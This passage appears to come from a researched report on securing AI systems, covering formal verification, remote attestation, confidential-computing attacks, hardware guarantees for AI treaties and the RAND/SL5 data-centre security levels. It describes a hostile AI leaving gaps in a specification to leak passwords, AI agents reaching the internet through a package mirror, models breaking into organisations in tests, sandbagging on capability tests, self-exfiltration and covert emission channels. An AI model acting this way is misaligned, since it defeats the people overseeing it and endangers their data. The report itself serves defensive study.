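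Parts of the compiler are also unverified. CompCert4Lean's theorem begins after another program has read and interpreted the C source text, and ends before other tools turn the instructions into a finished file. Unverified code passes data between these parts. The researchers tested the complete compiler on many programs, but testing can't rule out a rare error in the unverified parts.

SymCrypt's theorems cover the results of a calculation but not its timing. Engineers wrote the code so that its running time should not depend on secret data, but the compiler could undo this without changing any result. The program would then have a side channel, meaning that its running time could reveal secret data, even though every theorem still held. Microsoft looks for such leaks by testing the compiled programs.

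A proof of Signal's software assumes, among other things, that the mathematics behind its cryptography is sound. Libnanews explains that Signal's method for starting a conversation is designed to keep messages confidential even against a quantum computer, but that its check of the other person's identity still relies on older cryptography. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December affect that cryptography, an attacker might be able to impersonate a user. Malicious code elsewhere in the app could also copy messages before libsignal encrypts them.

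### Can an untrusted AI help write the specification?

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work shifts to deciding what to prove. Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind researchers as saying that most of their effort went "not into proofs but into specifications". According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri opposes letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to letting someone set their own exam. He prefers to have people review the goals.

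Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes one such arrangement. Agents help translate a public standard into a Lean specification, and people compare the two line by line. The specification is also a program, so engineers can run it on official examples with known answers. They also prove properties it should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. A careless mistake is unlikely to pass all of these checks.

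They work because the standard exists independently of the AI and the code. Without a standard, an agent might derive the specification from the code itself and describe the code's bugs as intended behaviour, so the proof would succeed even though the bugs remained.

A hostile AI could also leave a requirement out of a specification on purpose. For example, the gateway's specification might require it to contact only the package registry and return only approved packages, but not restrict what it may ask for. An agent could then request a package whose name contains part of a stolen password, and anyone who could read the registry's records would learn that part. To prevent this, the specification should also require every requested name to come from the approved list. A reviewer has to notice that this requirement is missing, which is harder than finding a mistake in one that is there.

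If the team had read all 26,000 of Signal's trusted lines themselves within the four weeks, they would have had to review about 1,300 lines every working day. At that speed, they could easily have overlooked a missing condition.

Engineers could ask another AI to search for gaps in the specification by writing a harmful program that still meets it, such as a gateway that leaks passwords through package names. If the AI succeeds, the checker can confirm that the program meets the specification and people can see the harm, so they don't have to trust this AI either. If it finds nothing, the specification may be complete, or the AI may have missed a gap or concealed one.

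## Can a computer prove what it is running?

A proof of correctness covers one exact version of a program. A customer who rents a server can't see whether it is running that version or one that the server's owner has altered. With attestation, hardware in the server signs evidence about which software the server has loaded, and the customer checks this evidence before sending anything secret.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

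Remote attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer fixes in each chip, where ordinary software can't read it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key. A valid signature therefore came from a genuine chip, unless someone has extracted the key or broken the signature scheme.

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks at start-up that blocks unsigned software. An old version with a known flaw would still pass, because its publisher once signed it, so some chips add rollback protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that these chips keep a version number in secure memory and reject firmware that is too old.

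Secure boot gives a distant customer no evidence that it took place. To provide some, each stage measures the next before starting it, which means calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. The chip combines the measurements in a running record. The record starts at zero, and software can change it in only one way:

new = H(old, measurement)

Suppose a computer loads firmware, then a kernel, then an application. If H is the hash function and each name stands for that program's hash, the record becomes r₁ = H(0, firmware), then r₂ = H(r₁, kernel), then r₃ = H(r₂, application). Anyone who has the correct programs can calculate r₃ in advance.

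If the operator installs a malicious kernel, the firmware adds the kernel's hash to the record before the kernel runs and can interfere. The kernel can then add measurements but can't remove any. To disguise itself, it would have to find a measurement that turns the record into the expected r₃, which would take about 10⁷⁷ guesses for a 256-bit hash.

An operator could also keep a good report from yesterday and present it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the customer's verifier (the program that checks the evidence) sends a new random number as a challenge, and the chip signs the record and the number together.

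An AI server needs two reports, one from its main processor and one from its AI accelerator, the graphics chip that runs the model. Intel's verification service checks the processor's report itself and forwards the accelerator's to Nvidia. If both match the approved values, the verifier can release a decryption key.

### Hiding a program from the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment shields running code and data from the rest of the machine. Without it, the owner could read the customer's data after the check, and attestation would be of little use. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) distinguishes Intel's older system, SGX, which protects selected parts of an application, from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine. The newer systems can run existing software, but their trusted computing base includes a complete operating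 system.

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, so an operator who looks at that memory sees only scrambled data. The operator can still see when the program runs and how much network traffic it produces, and can switch it off at any time.

AI models also need protection on the accelerator. To provide this, Nvidia's H100 measures its own firmware, sets up an encrypted connection to the protected part of the main processor, and signs a report, according to ACM Queue. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that access rules, rather than encryption, protect the accelerator's own memory. It also reports that on machines with several linked accelerators, customers can't yet verify the software that controls the switches between them.

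This protection has little effect on speed if engineers adapt their software to it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of the same models on one machine with protection on and off. With protection on, generating text was about 1% to 3% slower in well-configured software, but 30% to 40% slower in poorly suited set-ups, including standard software as shipped. Training on eight accelerators was 10% to 13% slower because the accelerators had to encrypt everything they sent one another.

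Yin and Wang measured a loss of 13% to 27% on a newer accelerator, although the calculations themselves ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the accelerator. Each transfer has a fixed set-up time, so many small transfers are much slower than a few large ones. In a simulation by Asad and Grunseid, a step with about 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long under protection. Bundling the commands reduced that to 1.04 times. Yin and Wang cut the time to load one large model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by rewriting the loader.

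The researchers in both studies work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang took many of their measurements only once. Even the studies' higher figures are small compared with the slowdown from calculating directly on encrypted data. That method needs no trusted hardware, but Forough and colleagues put it at 100 to 10,000 times slower.

### Weights that only an approved machine can open

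Suppose an AI developer wants a cloud company abroad to run its model without getting the weights. The developer could proceed as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the cloud company, which may copy it as often as it likes.
2. Experts inspect the program that will run the model. It loads the weights and answers questions, but has no function for exporting the weights. The developer calculates the record that this program, with its kernel and firmware, should produce.
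3. The cloud company starts the program in a trusted execution environment. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The developer's verifier sends a random number.
5. The processor signs a report containing the record, the number and the program's new public key. The accelerator signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
6. The verifier checks both signatures, the number and the record. It also checks that debugging, which would let the operator read the protected memory, is off.
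7. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program that made the report can open it.

If the operator adds a line of code that copies the weights to a disk, the record changes and the verifier does not send the key, so the operator has only an encrypted file.

The operator could still ask the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. The verifier also becomes a target, since anyone who can change its list of approved records can have the key released to their own program. If the verifier accepts even one false report, the operator can keep the weights for ever.

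### Forged reports for $159

Since September 2025, researchers have published four cheap attacks that require access to the inside of a server. Each uses a small device attached to the server's memory. The table is based on accounts by KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM; SecurityWeek (*WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*); Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026); and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026).

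| Attack | Result | Access needed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Read protected data on Intel and AMD servers | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| WireTap, 2025 | Extracted the key that signs an Intel server's SGX reports | Access to the server | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel servers, and passed Nvidia's attestation with no protection running | Access to the server and control of its software | Under $1,000 |
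| DDRop, September 2026 | Forged an Intel attestation report for a virtual machine with a backdoor | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | $159 in parts |

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts. They say earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacks can also be quick. WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

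TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for the weights example. With a key from one Intel server, the researchers could sign false reports for any computer. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different machine as if it came from their own. A dishonest cloud company could use these methods to run its own program without protection, send the developer a false report that looks genuine and receive the key to the weights.

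The chip makers have mostly declined to act. Intel said its memory encryption was not meant to protect against Battering RAM or WireTap, though it recommended an integrity feature on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on that attack. AMD planned no mitigation, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the Battering RAM researchers, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which concerns TEE.fail. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that DDRop can forge a report even with Intel's stronger integrity mode on.

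AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates that AMD issued as an extra precaution against a different physical attack, although that attack was also outside its threat model.

### Why physical attacks are out of scope

Chip makers have a technical reason to exclude these attacks. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, changed its encryption with every write and could detect old data. But it supported at most 512 MB of protected memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB on servers, about 2,000 times as much. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel achieved this by using simpler encryption, which always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. An observer can therefore see when a value recurs. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the processor can't detect whether the data it reads is current,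 because an old encrypted copy still decrypts correctly.

Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic, since Intel discontinued the more resistant version of SGX partly because it was slow.

The makers also expect the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the machines. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company with guards and a reputation to lose. The hospital is still protected against an outsider who hacks the hypervisor and an administrator who works remotely.

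If a customer distrusts the machines' owner, the owner is the most important attacker, and the makers have excluded it. An owner doesn't need to break in, and can practise on its own machines for months without anyone noticing. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that force a company to give them access. Yet vendors and cloud companies often advertise confidential computing as protection against the cloud provider itself.

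Customers could respond by accepting only machines in known locations. Intel suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. Both methods let customers distinguish an honest cloud company's servers from a server in a criminal's garage, but neither helps if the organisation vouching for the machine is the adversary.

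An attestation report may also come from a different machine than the one that receives the data. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying a report to an internet connection. With all seven, an attacker could still redirect the customer from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The problem affected a system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages.

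### Attacks that need no visit

Other attacks use software alone, so chip makers can't blame them on poor physical security. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports on AMD servers. It worked every time. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second software attack, published in September, with the same results.

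A verifier can normally deal with a flaw of this kind by rejecting reports from machines with old firmware, but this works only if the chip's keys are still secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software to extract the root secret from an older AMD server processor. The chip derives its signing keys from this secret. Anyone who has it can therefore sign a report that lists the latest firmware, whatever the machine is running, and a firmware update can't undo the leak.

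### Approved software can still be unsafe

Even a genuine report proves only that a machine loaded particular software. The standard Linux kernel in which OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws would pass attestation if its hash were on the approved list. The record also describes the software only as it was when loaded, so it does not change if an attacker takes over a program an hour later.

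Attestation is therefore most useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose engineers have proved that a gateway program never passes on a password. The proof covers a particular file, which has a particular hash. If a remote server's report contains that hash, a customer can conclude that the proof applies to the program on that server, as long as the assumptions behind both the proof and the report hold.

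The same applies to an AI model. A report can show that a company is using the exact weights that an independent laboratory tested, which rules out one form of cheating. It can't show that the tests were good enough, or that the model will behave in practice as it did in the laboratory.

A well-protected assistant can also follow a harmful instruction. Forough and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data without any action by the user. A trusted execution environment would not have helped, because the approved program itself leaked the data. Confidential computing also hides a customer's work from the cloud company, which would leave the company with less evidence when it looks for stolen models or criminal activity on its servers.

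### Checking claims about AI training

AI developers and governments might accept limits on dangerous training if they could be sure their rivals were keeping to them. But inspectors with full access would also learn those rivals' secrets. Attestation could let a country show that it had followed a rule while revealing little else.

Suppose two countries agree to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One of them trains a model on 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, and each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total is

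10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is within the limit. At 120 days it would exceed it. If every accelerator signed a count of its operations, approved software could add up the counts and reveal only that the total was below 10²⁶.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines such schemes in the most detail. It considers projects that use thousands of accelerators for months. An inspector has to check that a country has described its known computing truthfully and has no secret data centre. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

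| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly inspected devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters help to estimate total computing, and trusted machines repeat samples of the work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
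| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies look for violations on their own | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The six layers are not independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat the last three together. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it only one time in 64.

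Baker and colleagues have the least confidence in current chips, although signed records would give the clearest view of what the chips had done. Chip makers rarely hire leading outside experts to attack their products. The researchers also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of accelerators. The physical attacks since then support this judgement, because a state that wanted to cheat would own the data centre and could take as long as it liked.

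Attestation may be more useful between companies, or between a company and a regulator, if an independent cloud provider runs the machines. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without either side having to reveal its material to the other.

### A separate processor for the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed on the assumption that its owner may cheat. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this chip, which could sign statements about the work or block work that broke agreed rules. Anyone could inspect the chip's design.

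If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne explain that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past work if inspectors visit, because they would discover that a country had opened many enclosures. A promise about future work requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator when opened, because a country could otherwise leave the agreement, open the enclosures and keep using the accelerators.

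The proposal covers more than counting operations. A developer could encrypt a model so that only certain sealed devices could decrypt it, as in the weights example but with better protection against the owner. The devices could also confirm their approximate location, or refuse to continue a training run until the model had passed a test.

No one has yet shown that such an enclosure can resist a state. An attacker with physical access to an accelerator can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing the chip's power supply. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher undid Nvidia's factory locks on an accelerator this way, using equipment designed by GPT-6 Astra.

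Time is another problem. Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer started work. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Devices could be added to existing accelerators sooner, but they would be easier to circumvent.

Rival countries would also have to trust the manufacturer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Inspectors could also examine a random one in 1,000 devices in detail. If a country had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at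 least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model may require only one altered device, and the chance of catching that one is 0.1%.

### Who would control the rules?

Whoever controls hardware that can enforce an agreement can also use it for their own ends. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might stop an accelerator from working unless the owner installs an approved update every three months or so. This would keep security fixes up to date, but whoever approved the updates could shut down a competitor's research or a country's hospitals. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

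The proposals include safeguards. Updates could require approval from several countries, so that none could change the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a baseline set of rules as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. The mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Requiring many approvals makes abuse harder, but also lets one country block an urgent repair. It doesn't protect countries that have no vote. A government that controls the companies within its borders could also use the same hardware against its own citizens, whatever other governments agreed.

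Baker and colleagues describe a more modest arrangement in which a country licenses its own accelerators while foreign inspectors monitor the licences. The inspectors would know how much computing the country had authorised but could not switch anything off. If they found a violation, they would have to rely on diplomacy or sanctions, which deter less than automatic enforcement but are much harder to abuse.

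The rule itself may be badly chosen. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is easy to state and to count, but it would not stop a developer from building a dangerous model with a more efficient method. A limit on test scores is closer to what governments care about, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and a sealed processor would still sign the misleading score. Petrie and colleagues say that making such tests reliable is a very difficult open problem.

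## What would protect an AI data centre from a state attacker?

Chip makers leave defence against physical attacks to the data centre's operator. A state trying to steal an AI model can bribe a technician, tamper with a server on its way from the factory, or pick up the faint radio signals that electronics give off. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

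Some attack methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Defending against one method also doesn't make up for neglecting another. A perfectly patched server does little to protect the weights if an administrator keeps a second copy on a less secure server.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

RAND defines its Security Levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

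| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Login with a second factor, regular updates | – |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | 2 |
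| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

If layers of security were independent and a state had an even chance of getting through each, it would get through two layers in one attempt out of four and eight layers in one out of 256. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since one administrator may have the passwords for several.

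The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest, SL5. Some thought the measures for SL3 would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's description of SL5 is a compromise between such views. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. Evidence is scarce because states keep their best operations secret. Many of the national security experts said the public had never heard of the vast majority of the attacks they knew about.

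### How close are the laboratories?

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, best practice at leading AI laboratories is still below SL5, and on the present course AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches that level.

Even the lower security levels have no established standard. The programme for NIST's July workshop (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, an SL5 standard and a US government framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most widely used security standards don't fit AI model training. Laboratories therefore either secure their machines as they would an ordinary data centre or improvise.

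There is little public evidence about security at individual laboratories, partly because a company that described its weak points would help attackers. One known weak point was OpenAI's package mirror, which stayed online for about two months after agents first used it to reach the internet. That happened in a test environment, and the servers that store the weights may be much better protected, but a weakness that lasted two months would be useful to a state's hackers.

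### Starting with the slowest work

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make the top level achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, version 0.1. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 now. The draft therefore concentrates on the measures that take longest to put in place. A shielded building takes years to plan and construct. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a customer who asks later has to wait for another generation of chips. Setting up a staff vetting programme also takes time.

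Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as comparable to 1,000 people who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and are years ahead of public knowledge. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they develop, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

The main user of SL5 would be a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make it practical to cut the model off from the internet. RAND assumed that customers would need constant online access and called for more research on how to provide it at SL5. The Task Force has mostly avoided this problem, but a company that wants to sell the same model to the public still needs to solve it.

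### Enclaves, walls and custodians

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, though encrypted lines may join several sites. Two devices from different manufacturers encrypt the data on each line, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data. The weights are usable only in parts of the network called "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave stays in a single facility and runs only software that staff have tested and signed. Nobody may write and test code interactively there. When an AI model does research, its experiments run on confined machines outside the enclave.

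The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Shielding blocks radio signals, and power equipment keeps information from leaking through the electricity supply. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. This shielding also guards against an AI that might send messages by varying its machine's emissions.

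The AI accelerators should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators fall short of this because they rely on the protected part of the main processor. Approved operations that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, if one operation copies data into a buffer and another sends the buffer out with the results, an attacker could run them in turn to leak the weights. To prevent this, the accelerator could accept only approved sequences of operations, or run larger blocks that engineers have checked as a whole.

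Nearly all of RAND's experts worried about insiders. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest, called custodians, may enter the protected areas without an escort. Two authorised people must always be present. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a custodian. The company rechecks custodians every 13 months and other staff at least every 18 months. People in sensitive jobs must report foreign contacts, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

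An attacker can also get in through suppliers. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can get around every other protection, so the company keeps a list of its suppliers, extends its rules to their subcontractors, and inspects critical parts with methods such as X-rays. The draft treats training data as a supply too, because a foreign agency could plant text on the web that teaches a model to misbehave. The company holds outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

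Version 0.1 includes no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI. It does recognise that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data centre, and many of the draft's other measures would hinder this.

### Help from governments

A private company can check public records and interview an applicant's references, but it lacks a government's investigative powers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, and suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They are also unsure how closely a company can monitor its staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

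Governments also have better equipment. The US National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The same restriction applies to a US programme that approves trusted chip suppliers. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies whether its building meets the standard, and the Task Force asks whether such a certificate means much. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings together.

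### The computers inside the building

In NIST's draft SP 800-239 (July 2026), Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with the supercomputers that scientists use. Both have four similar zones, but the access and management zones of an AI data centre perform more functions.

| Zone | What it does | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trains and runs models on accelerators | One customer reads data that another left in an accelerator's memory |
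| Data storage | Holds training data and models | Someone poisons the data or steals a model |
| Access | Receives requests and moves data in and out | A rival asks millions of questions to train an imitation |
| Management | Configures and monitors the other zones | An attacker takes over the controllers that restart servers |

Those controllers, called baseboard management controllers, are small separate computers on each server's main circuit board. They work independently of the server's operating system, and administrators use them to restart or repair the server remotely. A controller can install firmware and control how the server starts, so an attacker who takes one over can get beneath the kernel and stay there even if the owner replaces the disk. All the controllers in a cluster share a management network, so an attack can spread from one to many. The Foundation for American Innovation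 recommends giving this network the strictest level of protection.

The Foundation also explains why ordinary defences work badly in a training cluster. Most security products inspect data that enters or leaves a network, but in a cluster nearly all the traffic passes between accelerators, too fast to inspect. Long training runs also save regular checkpoints so a failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a complete copy of the unfinished model, which an attacker could steal.

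Guo and Tomlinson leave the site, the building, its power and cooling, its staff and its supply chain to separate work, though they list supply-chain attacks and insiders among the threats and count autonomous AI agents as insiders. Their draft offers possible solutions, such as checking every request, even those from inside the network, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. But it doesn't set levels of protection for different attackers, so an operator can't use it to decide how much protection is enough. Guo and Tomlinson's draft is strongest on the parts of a data centre that the SL5 draft mostly leaves to other standards, and an operator worried about a state attacker would need both.

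### A narrow pipe for outgoing data

Guo and Tomlinson mention that a high-security data centre can limit the speed of its connections to the outside. The SL5 draft makes such a limit its last line of defence around each enclave. A model's weights are very large, while the answers people need from it are usually small. If hardware limits how fast data can leave, stealing the weights takes a long time even if nobody notices the theft.

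The time is the size of the weights divided by the speed. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so at 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second it takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. The last column of the table assumes that the thief first shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 3 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |
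| 1 kilobyte per second | 32 years | 8 years |

Thiergart and colleagues don't specify how fast data should be allowed to leave, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models were terabytes in size. Copying out a 5-terabyte model at 10 kilobytes per second would take about 16 years.

That speed is ample for people, at roughly 1,700 English words per second, or over 140 million a day. But it would severely constrain automated research, because 10,000 agents sharing the limit would get only one byte per second each. To work within this limit, the draft suggests deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before the answers leave the enclave, or having the protected model send out only plans for less capable models outside to carry out.

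The simplest way for a thief to weaken this defence is to compress the weights. The times in the last column assume the thief stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would make the model somewhat worse. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centres increasingly use 8-bit numbers. If the weights are already stored that way, the file is smaller and the thief gains less by compressing it.

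A thief who copies a model slowly may not finish before it goes out of date. If a laboratory replaces its model every six months, a thief copying 10 kilobytes per second could take 158 gigabytes in that time, which is 16% of a one-terabyte model or 63% of the compressed version. But if the new model is only a slight revision, the thief can continue copying the old one and later copy just the differences. If ten enclaves hold the same model, a thief could also copy a different tenth from each at the same rate, cutting the time to steal the full terabyte from 3.2 years to under four months.

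The thief also has to share each pipe with legitimate traffic. If monitoring would reveal any theft that used more than 5% of a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, taking one terabyte unnoticed would take 63 years. The data would still be inside the larger SL5 network, which has no outside connection, so the thief would also need a way out of that network.

An insider can bypass the network by carrying data out on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold a terabyte. This is one reason for searches, escorts and the rule that two people must be present. The draft also requires staff to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, so the people who handle the disks and the keys are obvious targets for bribery or blackmail.

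The limit offers almost no protection for smaller secrets. At 10 kilobytes per second, an attacker could extract 100 megabytes of source code in under three hours, and RAND notes that an engineer can memorise a model's basic design. A rival could also train an imitation of the model on answers that leave the enclave legitimately.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the first group when a small staff uses a very large model, and the second when a model answers the public or directs thousands of agents.

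### A vault that answers questions

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant boxes that sign documents on request but never release the key. RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI. Such a device would accept a question and return an answer, and the model's weights would exist in readable form only inside it. As with the sealed enclosures proposed for accelerators, opening the box could erase the keys.

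The module's main advantage is its narrow interface. An attacker can try thousands of commands on an ordinary server, and engineers can't check them all. A module that accepts only a few commands could be simple enough to verify formally. It could also contain the limit on outgoing data, so that no administrator could raise that limit.

This kind of module would be hard to scale up to a leading AI model. A bank's module protects keys of a few hundred or thousand bytes and does little calculation. A leading model needs many accelerators, which use a great deal of electricity and need cooling, so the module might have to be a whole rack or room. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A sealed module would therefore need enough spare parts to keep working, or a way for technicians to replace parts without gaining access to the weights.

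A module also suits some kinds of work better than others. Answering questions needs only a simple interface, but training constantly changes the weights, and researchers looking for signs of deception inside a model need to examine it in detail. A module would keep a thief from copying the model, but it wouldn't stop an authorised user from asking the model to write malware.

### What experts would do first

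For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. They gathered proposals in structured interviews, refined the list at a workshop, and ranked the proposals separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Specialists then wrote a detailed analysis of each proposal.

The experts ranked confidential computing 4th for importance, the weight module 8th and formal verification of security properties 9th. The top three were a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage, better sharing of incident information, and rules for what AI agents may do. The experts evidently don't expect technology alone to stop states. None of the three technical measures is in the top six for cost-effectiveness. A library of security resources came first on that measure, which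 is unsurprising because a website costs much less than a new kind of chip.

With so few experts, the difference between 8th and 9th place means little. Some of the people who ran the study also have a financial interest in its results. Three work for Irregular, which built the test environments from which Claude models broke into real organisations. Irregular sells security testing and audits, and standards for security testing came 2nd for cost-effectiveness. Its researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another team member co-founded Watertight AI, whose products are closely related to the recommendation on formal verification. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with them in mind.

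The disclosure mentions no commercial stake in confidential computing or the weight module. But two of the senior researchers had also worked on RAND's 2024 report, which recommended both. The ranking is therefore better evidence that specialists still support the ideas than that a new group reached the same conclusion.

### Costs and objections

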